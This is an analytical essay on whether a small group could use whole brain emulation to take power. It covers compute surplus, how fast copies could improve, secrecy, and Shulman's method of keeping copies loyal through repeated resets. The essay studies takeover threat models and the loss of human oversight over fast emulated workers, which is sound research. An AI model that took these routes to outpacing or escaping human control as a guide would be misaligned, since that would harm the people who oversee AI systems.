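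Hanson developed the point in a post called *Total Tech Wars*. He argued that any new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a battle. People who believe the description will hoard their discoveries and prepare to fight, and their rivals must then do the same, so a total war exists whenever "any substantial group believes it exists". Apart from its size, Hanson saw nothing about emulation that made it more warlike than other cost-cutting inventions. Unlike nuclear weapons, it has peaceful uses, and companies would adopt it because it was profitable. He also noted that governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimate the benefits of being first.

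Shulman claimed that states with no material interest in peace tend to be less peaceful, and that a state able to disarm all the others safely will tend to do it, though he denied thinking peace impossible. Because states spend very little on helping foreigners, he also expected them to give any unclaimed resources to their own citizens or leaders. Miller thought that war is rare today mostly because it brings no net benefit. He said that more than a third of men among the Yanomamö of the Amazon die in warfare. Hanson accepted that war can be beneficial and asked for reasons to think it would be in this case.

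Yudkowsky argued that whether Hanson's warning about self-fulfilling beliefs applies depends on how smooth progress is. If progress is smooth, nobody can take over, even by hoarding discoveries, and if it comes in huge jumps, somebody will get the chance to take over even if everyone shares. Beliefs matter between these extremes, where a project can pull ahead by hoarding its results but stays level with the others if it shares them. Yudkowsky thought that AI progress would come in huge jumps. Emulation as Hanson describes it, with thousands of small improvements accumulating across an industry, seems to fall in between.

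If so, Hanson's warning is correct but does not reduce the danger. A handful of executives or officials who believed they were in a race could start one by keeping their results secret. Hanson said he would fight if he knew he was in a total war, and insiders who had convinced themselves they were in one would presumably do the same. Miller expected governments to be convinced early. He thought they would spend trillions on rival programmes once cheap emulations looked inevitable, and that the American and Chinese militaries would both rush even though they would prefer to go slowly.

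The disagreement is partly about timing. While a project still depends on outsiders, it has good material reasons to avoid conflict with them, and Hanson's account of a normal industry describes it well. The tendencies Shulman describes apply more once the copies have taken over the work, so a lead that ended before then would probably be harmless.

### How long a year is for a fast copy

Hanson's year is a calendar year, but a copy might experience much more or less time than that. In *The Age of Em*, emulations typically run at about a thousand times human speed, so a one-year lead would give the leader's copies about a thousand years of experience. Miller, however, expected the first emulation to be so demanding to run that it would reach perhaps a tenth of human speed, and would experience only about five weeks in the same year.

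According to *The Age of Em*, the hardware cost of an emulation also rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so one copy at a thousand times human speed costs about as much as a thousand copies at normal speed. Running copies faster therefore gives the project no extra hours of work from the same computers, but it does help with work that is hard to divide up, such as following a long chain of reasoning. Fast copies would be useful for programming, which is much of the work of making emulations cheaper, but experiments on brain tissue would still take as long as usual.

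The copies' speed would make it harder for outsiders to react. The leaks in Hanson's account happen when employees change jobs, suppliers talk or journalists ask questions, which takes weeks or months. Fast copies could do decades of work in that time. Even the project's own managers would struggle to keep up. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey calculated that ordinary emulations would live through three or four years between an owner's daily checks. Copies in top management might do thousands of years of work in the same day. McCluskey expected companies that insisted on human control to lose to companies that gave their emulated managers more freedom.

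A one-year lead could therefore be decisive if the copies are fast, cheap and numerous, but it is short if they are slow and expensive. We can't tell which from Hanson's estimate of the lead, because it doesn't cover how cheap hardware will be when the first emulation works.

### How long AI developers stay ahead

There is no lead in human emulation to measure, so the nearest evidence comes from AI. Several groups track how long "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the best "closed" models, which developers keep on their own servers.

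Most recent estimates of the gap are under a year. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI put it at an average of three months, using an index that combines many tests, and it found an average of four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap in hacking skills at four to seven months for leading 2026 models, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

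Followers may look closer than they are, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public data and eight to ten months on those with private data. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives the longest estimate, that open models have always been six to 18 months behind.

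These figures are surprisingly close to Hanson's guess of about a year. They suggest that a developer can't keep a capability to itself for long just by restricting access. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had caught up enough that the debate about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, no longer mattered.

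The comparison has limits. A leader's closest rival is often another closed developer, so the lead may be shorter than the gap between closed and open models. But the figures cover only released models, and a company may have a stronger one in private. Rivals can also test a released model and study its answers, which they couldn't do with copies that a project kept to itself. A rival would also have to scan a brain as well as write the software.

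Selling early might even lengthen a lead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. An emulation project might learn from its customers in the same way. The market that Hanson expected to spread the technology would then help the leader.

The AI figures are weak evidence about secrecy, because a rival that catches up in four months may have learned the leader's methods or worked them out independently. Shulman cited Google, the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies and various militaries as organizations that kept secrets well. Hanson replied that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more to one another than early humans leaked to chimpanzees, not that secrets are impossible to keep. His claim is surely true, but it rules out only a lead as large as the one humans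 have over chimpanzees. A project could leak far more than early humans did and still keep its method secret for a year.

The project's own staff might be the most likely people to reveal the project, by boasting about it. Miller thought that firms and rich individuals would accept large losses to build the first emulation because it would guarantee them a place in history. Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly when it had not. Insiders who planned to seize power with a human emulation would need colleagues willing to achieve something historic and keep it secret.

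## The case for scanning trusted insiders first on purpose

Some people who take the danger of a takeover seriously still think it is safest to start with a small group chosen for their character. Shulman, for example, described how the first copies could seize control, but he also thought that leaving the choice to the market might turn out worse.

### Choosing values before competition does

In his 2010 paper, Shulman imagines a market with no limits on copying, in which a slightly more productive group of copies can replace other groups by outbidding them for computers. Suppose a change to the software raises output but might also cause insanity or alter a copy's values. Groups that refuse the change lose their computers to groups that accept it. After enough such changes, the survivors might retain nothing that earlier people, biological or emulated, would recognise as worthwhile.

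Shulman thought emulations would probably try to set up a single world authority to stop this, but competition might already have given them inhuman values by the time they succeeded. He therefore suggested shaping the first emulations "through careful selection, testing, and cultivation". The best candidates would be highly productive and have suitable values and views about personal identity. Teachers could also train many copies of one person in different ways and continue with those that turned out best.

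This method works equally well for bad values. Shulman says that a government staffed by reliable copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He writes that "we" might do best to shape the first emulations, but he doesn't say who "we" are. In practice, whoever controlled the scanner would shape them. Every copy would also share any flaw that the selectors missed. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky warned that smart people who seemed nice at first might all slowly go insane in the same way.

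Shulman suggested that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might run a closed project. He expected their copies to stay united because they would know what their unity was preventing, and to settle disagreements by something like a vote. Only copies of the people the project had picked would be able to vote.

The 2010 paper also describes an arrangement that does not depend on one trusted group. Two governments that distrust each other could staff joint inspection teams with copies of people from both sides, any of whom could raise the alarm independently. To prevent the inspectors from leaking either side's secrets, the team could send only short, public messages, and operators would regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state. This would be a better safeguard than relying on anyone's good character, but it requires two groups of comparable power. Once one group was far ahead,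 it would have little reason to let the other inspect it.

### Why a monopoly might prevent accidents

Someone who owned an emulation could try to make it smarter by trial and error. They would change many copies at random, test them, keep the smartest and repeat. Nobody would need to understand how the brain works, so this might become possible early. But they would be selecting only for intelligence, and nothing would keep the copies' values from changing. After many rounds, the result might be far smarter than the original and care about different things.

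Operators could reduce this risk by leaving long gaps between rounds to give each improved generation time to work out how to protect its values. They could also stop after modest gains and ask the slightly smarter emulations to design safe AI instead. Both precautions are slow, and a competitor that skipped them would pull ahead. Everyone with the technology would therefore have to agree to them, which is easier if a regulator controls access or there is only one owner.

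This argument is good if accidents are the main danger, but a monopoly makes things worse if the main danger is an owner with bad aims, because nobody is left to oppose the owner. Heavy regulation looks better than a monopoly against both dangers, provided the regulators are not insiders who want to be copied.

Even a careful owner might struggle to find careful people to scan, because a scan that will probably kill the person attracts the least cautious volunteers. The trial-and-error method would also produce many mentally broken copies, since most random changes to a brain damage it. Only someone untroubled by that would keep using the method, so the emulations that improved themselves fastest would tend to be the least cautious and the least squeamish. A monopolist could turn reckless volunteers away, but a project in a race might accept anyone who came forward.

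Improving emulations might also make them less human. At a workshop summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, suggested that some highly capable emulations might not be quite human, and that giving up part of their humanity might bring them some other advantage. If so, a trusted first group would have to choose between keeping its lead and remaining the people whom others had trusted.

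### A few fast minds to the rescue

The most hopeful argument for a trusted first group is that it could make AI safe in time. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* argues that people who worry about AI usually want either to slow it down or to make safety researchers more productive, and that emulation offers a third option: running the same researchers faster. OpenAI's Superalignment project had a similar aim, to build an automated safety researcher. But an emulation's motives would come from a human being, so there might be better grounds for trusting it than for trusting a language model. davidad called his proposal the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding.

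The dialogue mentions only alignment researchers, meaning people who try to give AI systems the right goals, as candidates for scanning. It does not say which ones or who would choose them. This is a serious gap because the argument depends on the first minds being trustworthy. The people most likely to propose such a plan work on AI safety themselves, so they would be choosing among their colleagues.

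The plan would also need an enormous organisation. The participants calculated that a brain swollen elevenfold in each direction for expansion microscopy would fill about 1.9 cubic metres. Imaging it in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. Using X-rays from synchrotrons, a kind of particle accelerator, might reduce the imaging bill to about $3 billion, but only if the shapes of cells and synapses reveal their chemistry. The LessWrong memo's later figure of 16,000 microscopes for a year implies nearly 400 times less microscope time, so neither estimate deserves much weight. On the dialogue's numbers, an international consortium would probably spread the work over 10 to 100 sites. Its member governments would presumably want a say in who went first, and they might not pick safety researchers.

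*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* rejects the rescue argument. It predicts that emulation will arrive after AI of general human ability, and estimates that an hour of an emulation's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of the same person's work. The memo also gives reasons to doubt that a human emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. Developers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have tested the model far more. A slightly inaccurate emulation might in effect be drunk or insane, and even a perfect one would face circumstances that no human has experienced.

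The memo finds one situation in which a rescue might work: governments stop AI development worldwide for long enough to finish an emulation. It gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all and, if so, a 10% chance of such a moratorium. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would bring the first emulation forward by about 0.3 months.

That head start matters only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulation was ready. If the moratorium has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month and the emulation takes *T* months to build, then the probability that a head start of *d* months makes the difference is roughly

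*h* × *d* × e<sup>−*hT*</sup>.

This is largest when *h* = 1/*T*. With *T* at 12 months and *d* at 0.3, the maximum is about 0.9%, and the memo uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure. If an emulation that arrived in time reduced the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the $100 million would reduce that risk by about three in a million overall. The inputs are guesses, but raising either of the 10% figures to 100% would improve the result only tenfold.

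If emulations turned out to be fast and cheap, the uploaded insiders would be dangerous, because a group able to solve AI safety quickly could also build an AI that obeyed only the group. In his debate with Hanson, Shulman asked whether a million fast copies, after a century of study that took eight hours of ordinary time, could fail to build superhuman AI within a month.

### Taking the group's word for it

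To accept the rescue argument, outsiders must believe both that there is an emergency and that this group is fit to handle it. The insiders would know the most about the technology, but they would also be judging their own characters, and they would have a great deal to gain from judging them favourably. They might be entirely sincere, since people seldom think of their own values as dangerous.

An emergency is also a common excuse for taking power. In Hanson's parody of total-war thinking, a speaker insists that the enemy is dedicated to ruling everything and that the speaker's own side must tolerate no internal conflict. Miller replied that this would become "rather sound advice" if the benefits of war rose enough. Both were right, so insiders would use the same words whether the emergency was real or invented. Their conduct would be better evidence, especially whether they let anyone outside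 the group veto a scan.

At the workshop that Wiley summarises, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether the world would be safer with a small group of sages overseeing its AIs or with the collective wisdom of the masses. Goertzel thought a small group was already in charge, made up of corporate and military leaders who had happened to gain power and whom nobody had selected for wisdom. He preferred democratic control. Wiley disagreed, because crowds can turn into mobs and majorities can mistreat minorities. Those are real problems with democracy, but they give no reason to expect the owners of a brain scanner to be wise.

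### Whether power changes people

Experiments on power offer some evidence about whether good people chosen by the project would stay good, though the effects are small and inconsistent.

*When those who know do share* reports three experiments that compared people with high and low power. The researchers counted how many important facts each participant shared that no other participant knew. In the first experiment, among participants whose goal was to do well at the task, those with high power shared an average of 0.80 facts and those with low power 1.71. The correlation measuring the predicted corrupting effect, where 0 means no relation, was 0.24 with 127 participants. It fell to 0.14 in the second experiment, with 123 participants, and to 0.09 in the third, with 185. Among participants in the third experiment whose goal was to help the group, people with high and low power both shared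 an average of 2.06 facts.

This is mildly encouraging for a project that recruits people with a common purpose. But the experiments measured how people treat their partners, and a united group of copies might share everything with each other and still treat outsiders badly.

*Taming the Lion* combined results from 474 people and found almost no overall correlation between power and conflict (0.01). Powerful people also tended to have higher status, which went with less conflict. After adjusting for status, the correlation between power and conflict rose to 0.10, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067). If the pattern is real, conflict is more likely when people have power without status. Emulations that ran much of the economy but had no legal rights might be in that position.

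*Out of Control!?* reviews studies suggesting that power makes people more selfish and less empathetic, but also newer work in which it amplifies the dispositions they already have. For example, people who felt powerful behaved more antisocially when they focused on themselves as individuals than when they focused on their social ties. If amplification is the main effect, careful selection would help a great deal, but selectors would still have to detect traits that might not show clearly until candidates had much more power.

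All of these findings warrant caution. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* retested a claim that feeling powerful improves performance at golf and darts. The original effect was 0.71 standard deviations, and four new experiments found 0.09. These experiments did not test moral behavior, but they show that a large effect of power in the laboratory can almost disappear when retested.

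The experiments are a poor guide to a takeover. Participants had a little power for a short time, under an experimenter's control, whereas the first copies might have nearly unlimited power indefinitely. The studies also didn't test how powerful people act once they no longer need other people's labour. Shulman thought this would remove a selfish reason to treat others well.

### Whether the research itself does harm

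In 2026, critics of emulation research made an objection that applies even if everyone in the project is trustworthy. They accept that a finished human emulation would be very helpful, but they argue an unfinished one would help AI developers build dangerous systems sooner. They think solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would make the world less safe.

They reason that some parts and processes of the brain are much easier to copy than others, so a project will have working pieces long before it can copy a whole person. AI developers could enlarge one of these pieces, such as a model of mouse cortex, and train it like any other neural network. The result might have some of the brain's abilities but lack human kindness, which probably depends on other parts. The project would also be tempted to fill the gaps in its own model with machine learning, which would make the model more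 capable but no more human.

One reply is that much emulation research reveals little about how intelligence works. A wiring diagram records the brain at a single moment, and neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex without showing AI developers how to build intelligence. Maps of the deeper regions that produce drives such as compassion might also help with AI safety. Wiley reports that at the 2019 workshop, Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that a project could reproduce neurons without learning much about the brain's algorithms. The critics answer that a useful emulation has to learn, so the project must discover how neurons change with experience, which would be valuable knowledge for AI developers.

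Another reply is that AI is advancing quickly anyway. The dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* raises the possibility that AI will arrive too soon for the concern to matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that $100 million spent on emulation before AI reaches general human ability would speed up AI by only about a day. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $10 billion project would speed it up by about three months, enough to matter to people trying to beat AI.

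The critics also point out a tension in the rescue argument. If human brains can still do something important that AI cannot, pieces of a brain would be valuable to AI developers, and if they can't, it is unclear what the rescuers would contribute. Supporters can answer that the rescuers would contribute trustworthiness rather than ability, but they then have to show that an emulation would be easier to trust than an AI.

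A closed project could try to solve the problem by keeping the pieces secret until the whole emulation works, though the critics doubt that such a large project could avoid leaks for the many years it would need. Insiders who believed the critics would still have a reason to try secrecy, and tighter secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to find out whose brain the project meant to scan first.

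## How many copies the first group could run, and how fast they could improve

Shulman expected a state project to run many millions of copies almost immediately. The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that all the AI chips in the world could run about 2,000 in 2026. Much of the disagreement about insiders comes from this difference, because twenty million copies of an engineer could staff a government, while twenty would only make a useful department. The number of copies depends on the compute surplus, meaning how many emulations the available hardware can affordably run when the first one works.

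### Which requirement arrives last

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate the surplus by simulating the technology's development 100,000 times with random inputs. Each run drew a level of biological detail, which set the computing power an emulation would need, and a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It also drew a future path for computer prices, based on an S-shaped curve fitted to historical data. Serious research began at a random date within 30 years. Scanning took about ten years from then, give or take ten, and the time needed for the neuroscience to turn a scan into a working model varied much more. The first emulation arrived once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

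Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg then asked how many emulations a million dollars of hardware could run when the last one arrived, and called that number "overshoot". He chose a million dollars because an emulation at that price would roughly compete with a human worker.

If hardware comes last, the emulation arrives as soon as the project can afford exactly one, so the number of emulations per million dollars is always between 0.001 and 1. It is 0.001 if the project spends a billion dollars on the emulation and 1 if it spends a million.

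If neuroscience or scanning is the last technology to be ready, computers may have been getting cheaper for decades by then. The densest half of Sandberg's results stays below 1,000 emulations per million dollars, but the top quarter reaches several billion and the top tenth reaches 10<sup>16</sup>. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the most extreme results, which require the brain to be unexpectedly simple and a breakthrough to come very late.

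He also said the inputs were his own guesses, and the results change a lot with the price data. With older price data, neuroscience came last in 51% of the successful scenarios and hardware in only 32%. With a plain exponential curve, the median arrival date moved from 2064 to 2115, hardware usually came last, and the surplus was generally small. So the 56% figure is weak evidence of the real odds. The contrast between the cases is more reliable, because it depends only on whether computers have had time to get ahead.

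### How the guesses compare with newer estimates

Neuroscientists expect human emulation later than Sandberg does. In the survey *What are memories made of?*, the median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2075 and a 50% chance by about 2125. Igarashi, in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations*, extrapolates trends in computing and measurement and expects a cell-level simulation of a human brain some time after 2044. If the science causes the delay, later dates mean a larger surplus of computing power.

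Estimates of the hardware needed still vary widely. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations a second, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call the requirement "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10<sup>16</sup> as a reference value for the brain's computation, but warns that this much computing would not necessarily reproduce a mind. According to the LessWrong memo, an actual emulation would need about 20,000 H100 chips, at a cost of $40,000 an hour. Its author worked out these figures with an AI model's help and calls them rough.

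At $40,000 an hour, one emulation would cost about $350 million a year, so a million dollars would pay for about 0.003 of one for a year. Sandberg used the price of buying hardware and the memo uses the price of renting it, but if someone solved the neuroscience tomorrow, the surplus would still be about as small as in Sandberg's hardware-last case.

Sandberg's model probably overstates how fast the surplus would grow after that. He counted only processing power, because he expected projects to have enough storage many years earlier. But memory and the links between chips are the tighter constraints, and Zanichelli and colleagues find that both improve more slowly than processing power. El Capitan, a leading supercomputer of 2024, has about 42,400 times the processing power of the Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

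Suppose the science takes another twenty years and costs fall by one of these two ratios. If they fall by the ratio for memory, an emulation would cost about $650,000 a year, and a million dollars would run one or two copies. If they fall by the ratio for processing power, it would cost about $8,000 a year, and the same money would run about 120. Either number of copies would be enough to transform a company, but neither is close to several billion.

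The newer evidence also suggests that hardware is unlikely to be the last requirement met. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Computers can already run networks the size of a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion simplified neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. They also name the shortage of detailed recordings as a key problem. Their network is not an emulation of anyone, since they estimated its layout from MRI scans, set its connection strengths at random and left out learning.

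One of their methods shows why a real person would be harder to run. In tests on a small part of the network, they cut memory use to 21.8% of the original by regenerating synapses from random numbers as needed. This worked because the synapses were random to begin with. The computer would have to store a scanned person's synapses, because they hold that person's memories and skills.

### What each order would mean for insiders

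If hardware is the last required technology to be ready, insiders would gain little at first, because they would have one emulation that costs up to a billion dollars and does one person's work. Outsiders would also have warning, as Hanson expected in this case, because projects would already have emulated smaller animals. The workforce could grow only as fast as the project could get more or cheaper hardware, which would give rivals time to catch up.

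If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, the first group to succeed could run thousands of copies as soon as its model worked, because it might already have scans and enough computers. Sandberg, like Hanson, expects a surprise in this case, since the breakthrough might follow a long period without visible progress. The project's engineers would know that the model worked before anyone else did. This case is the closest to Shulman's scenario, and the evidence about data makes it more likely than Sandberg's estimate of 35%.

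If scanning is the last technology to be developed, the hardware and cell models will already be ready. Sandberg expects that a few people might then serve as the templates for many emulations. Whoever controlled the first scanner would choose those people, so the order in which people are scanned matters most in this case, even though it was the least common case in his model.

Expensive scanning would limit the number of templates even if it did not come last. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping one mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the map. AI may remove most of the checking, but the LessWrong memo still puts the microscope parts for a one-year human scan at $1–2 billion. Working out the rules by which neurons behave, by contrast, would be mostly a one-time expense for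 the whole field, according to the memo. The project would therefore need only more hardware to run a second copy of the first person, but it would need another scan to add a second person. It could reuse its microscopes, but at that pace it would add only about one person a year.

### Whether an earlier emulation would be safer

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Insiders who succeeded early could run only a few copies, which would think slowly. Society would have years to adapt while hardware improved.

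The argument is sound if the amount of computing an emulation needs is fixed and only the date the science is finished is uncertain. Finishing ten years sooner then removes ten years of hardware progress from the surplus. But an early date is not reassuring on its own, because emulation might arrive early as a result of needing much less computing than people expected, and the surplus could then be large from the start. In Sandberg's model, emulation also tended to arrive earlier when neuroscience or scanning was the last requirement to be met than when hardware was.

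The AI industry's stock of chips also complicates the argument, because an emulation project could rent them or a government could seize them. The LessWrong memo uses a forecast that this stock will grow from the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 100 million a year later, which would raise the maximum number of emulations from 2,000 to 5,000. While the stock grows that fast, even a short delay adds a lot to the surplus.

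Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If insiders upload themselves first, though, the number of different people scanned matters more than the number of emulations. A thousand emulations would make it harder for any one group to dominate if they were scans of a thousand strangers, but not if they were all copies of the chief engineer. Scanning early therefore helps only if the scans include people the insiders did not choose. The paper's conclusions also depend on whether computer security is good enough to stop outsiders from stealing computing time.

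### Renting the first machine

A project could run its first emulation before it could afford to buy the hardware. In a post reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, James Miller imagined a group with $300 million to spend. If the group only wanted to prove that its emulation worked, it would do better to rent off-peak computing than to buy a $300 million computer. Renting could give it the use of roughly $3 billion of hardware for a thousand hours.

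Miller expected the first emulation to run at about a tenth of human speed. At that speed, a thousand hours of rented computer time would give it about a hundred hours of experience, which is enough for a convincing demonstration but not for much research. At the LessWrong memo's prices, $300 million would run seven or eight emulations at human speed for a thousand hours.

Renting hardware and running emulations slowly would bring the first success forward. Miller's group rents ten times as much hardware as it could buy and runs its emulations at a tenth of human speed, so it can succeed when computing is still a hundred times too expensive for a project that buys its machines and runs emulations at human speed. If prices halved every two years, that would be about 13 years earlier. Sandberg's model includes neither renting nor slow emulations, so it may underestimate how much warning a costly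 first success would give.

If the surplus were large, though, renting would help insiders, because they could assemble a big workforce for a few weeks without building a data centre. But the owners of the machines could cut them off, and a customer asking for tens of thousands of chips would attract attention. A state project or a large AI developer would avoid both problems because it could use its own machines.

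### Many copies or fast copies

If cost rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumed, a project with a surplus could run fewer copies at a higher speed and get the same total hours of work. Hardware for 1,000 copies at human speed could instead run 100 copies at ten times that speed.

The LessWrong memo estimates that on present hardware, copies could run at no more than about five times human speed. The software simulates the brain in steps of 100 microseconds, and every chip has to finish its part of one step before the next can begin. The chips therefore have 100 microseconds to compute each step at human speed, 20 at five times human speed, and 10 at ten times. The memo calculates that 20,000 H100s need about 11 microseconds per step for the arithmetic alone, which is too slow for ten times human speed.

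Giving each copy more chips would speed up the arithmetic, but it wouldn't eliminate the delay in sending signals between machines. At a hundred times human speed, each step must finish in one microsecond, and Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 microseconds for a single hop across their supercomputer's network. The thousandfold speeds in Hanson's book would therefore require a different kind of machine.

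Existing simulations are slower than a living brain. The largest one the memo cites had 86 billion simplified neurons and ran on 14,000 graphics chips at about 1/120 of real time. GeekWire reported that a much more detailed model of a mouse's cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

If these limits hold, a surplus would give insiders many copies that think at roughly human speed. The copies could do a great deal of easily divided work, such as testing thousands of small software changes or watching thousands of cameras. They would be much less able to act before outsiders could react, since a one-year lead would give each copy at most five years of experience.

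### Shulman's growth equation

The initial number of copies is only part of the danger, because the copies could work on reducing the computing each of them needs. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* describes this loop with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the total number of researcher-years the project has spent improving emulations. The hardware, *h*, is the computing available to the project, which Shulman treats as fixed in the short run. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on *s*.

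The project therefore has *h* × *e* emulated researchers, and each adds one researcher-year to the stock every year:

d*s*/d*t* = *h* *e*(*s*)

Shulman did not say what *e*(*s*) looks like, and a reader of the post asked whether someone could explain the idea with equations. A simple choice is

*e*(*s*) = *c* *s*<sup>*a*</sup>,

where *c* is a constant and *a* measures how much past research improves efficiency. If *a* is 0.5, doubling the stock of knowledge lets the same hardware run 41% more copies. If *a* is 1 it runs twice as many, and if *a* is 2 it runs four times as many.

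Suppose that the project has already done 10,000 researcher-years of work and starts with 10,000 emulated researchers. These numbers are purely illustrative. If *x* is the stock of knowledge as a multiple of its starting value, the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *x*<sup>*a*</sup>, with time in years. The time needed to reach *x* is then

*t* = (*x*<sup>1−*a*</sup> − 1) / (1 − *a*),

or the natural logarithm of *x* when *a* is exactly 1.

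| *a* | First doubling of *s* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Emulated researchers after three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | 1.66 years | 28,000 |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 80,000 |
| 2 | 0.50 years | 0.25 years | 0.13 years | 640,000 |

When *a* is 0.5, each doubling of knowledge takes longer than the one before. When *a* is 1, knowledge doubles every 0.69 years for as long as the equation holds. When *a* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and knowledge would become infinite after one year. No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then.

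If the project has ten times as much hardware, the right-hand side of the equation is ten times larger, so everything happens ten times sooner. The first doubling takes about 30 days when *a* is 0.5 and 25 days when *a* is 1, and the runaway when *a* is 2 comes after about five weeks. Each doubling still takes longer than the last when *a* is 0.5, and the same time when *a* is 1.

Shulman's wording suggests a stronger claim. He wrote that steady doubling needs a different function *e*(*s*) for each amount of hardware, that much less hardware would slow progress "to a crawl", and that ten times more would cause an "immediate explosion". In the equation, steady doubling needs *e* to be proportional to *s* however much hardware there is, so his statement is correct only if "steady doubling" means doubling at one particular rate. Extra hardware can cut the doubling time from eight months to less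 than one, which might well look like an explosion to a rival or a regulator, but it cannot produce runaway growth when returns are diminishing.

Hardware could change the pattern if it grew with the research. Suppose the copies earn money and the project spends it on computers, so that *h* rises in proportion to *s*<sup>*b*</sup>. The combined exponent is then *a* + *b*, and if *a* and *b* are both 0.5, *s* would double at a steady rate. Shulman's assumption that *h* stays fixed is reasonable for a few weeks but not for a few years.

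The value of *a* matters even more if efficiency has a ceiling. The LessWrong memo cites an estimate that matching the brain's abilities takes about a thousand times less computing than the memo's figure for a detailed emulation. If the copies could cut the computing they need by at most a factor of a thousand, they would reach that limit in just under a year when *a* is 2, and in about seven years when *a* is 1. When *a* is 0.5, they would need about 2,000 years, or 200 with ten times the hardware. Nobody has measured *a* for emulation. Hanson's forecast of large early efficiency gains followed by small ones implies that *a* would start high and then fall, so the copies might improve quickly and then slow down.

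The example also assumes 10,000 emulated researchers at the start. At 20,000 H100s each, they would need 200 million chips, five times the forecast world stock of AI chips for the end of 2026. A project with 1% of that stock could run 20 copies. Growth in the equation is then 500 times slower, and with *a* at 1 the first doubling takes about 350 years. The project's human staff, or its AI systems, would do almost all the research, and the copies would hardly affect the pace. Shulman's loop therefore needs a large compute surplus to start.

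### What the equation leaves out

The equation counts only researcher-years, but some of the work involves waiting. To learn how neurons change with experience, researchers have to grow them in dishes, and the LessWrong memo estimates that the cells take one to three months to mature. Copies could simulate the cells instead, but the memo estimates that a simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one with current methods. The simulations would also have to share computers with the copies.

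The time it takes to build factories limits *h*. Copies might design a better memory chip in a week, but they would have to wait for human workers and outside suppliers to build the production line.

Energy would also limit the number of copies. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, an emulation used far more energy than a living brain, and in some, a single emulation needed more than the world's current electricity production. His model left out the cost of that energy. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so one copy running on 20,000 of them would draw about 14 megawatts before cooling. A thousand copies would need 14 gigawatts, roughly the output of fourteen large nuclear reactors. The group would have difficulty getting that much power and could not hide its use.

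Testing also takes time, because any change that reduces the computing power a copy needs might also damage its judgement or loyalty, and some damage might not show for months. At five times human speed, a modified copy would take ten weeks to live through a year of its own experience under observation. With *a* at 1 and ten times the hardware, the stock of knowledge would double nearly three times in those ten weeks. Insiders would have to slow down for the tests or hand their project to copies they had not finished checking.

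## Whether the copies would stay united and control their own computers

A large workforce of copies would give insiders power only if the copies acted together and nobody else could switch them off. Shulman argued in 2010 that emulations could be far more united than any human organisation. But his argument is about the copies' motives and barely addresses who runs their computers. Anyone else who controlled those computers could pause even copies loyal to the insiders.

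### How resets would keep copies loyal

Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, and he gives a four-step method for producing one.

1. Operators save the state of an emulation whose motives suit them. Every copy they start from that file begins with the same motives.
2. They test copies exhaustively by questioning them, putting them in staged situations and inspecting the emulation software directly.
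3. They put fresh copies to work for a short time only, because experience can change a copy's aims (value drift).
4. They delete each copy before it has drifted far, and start another from the same file.

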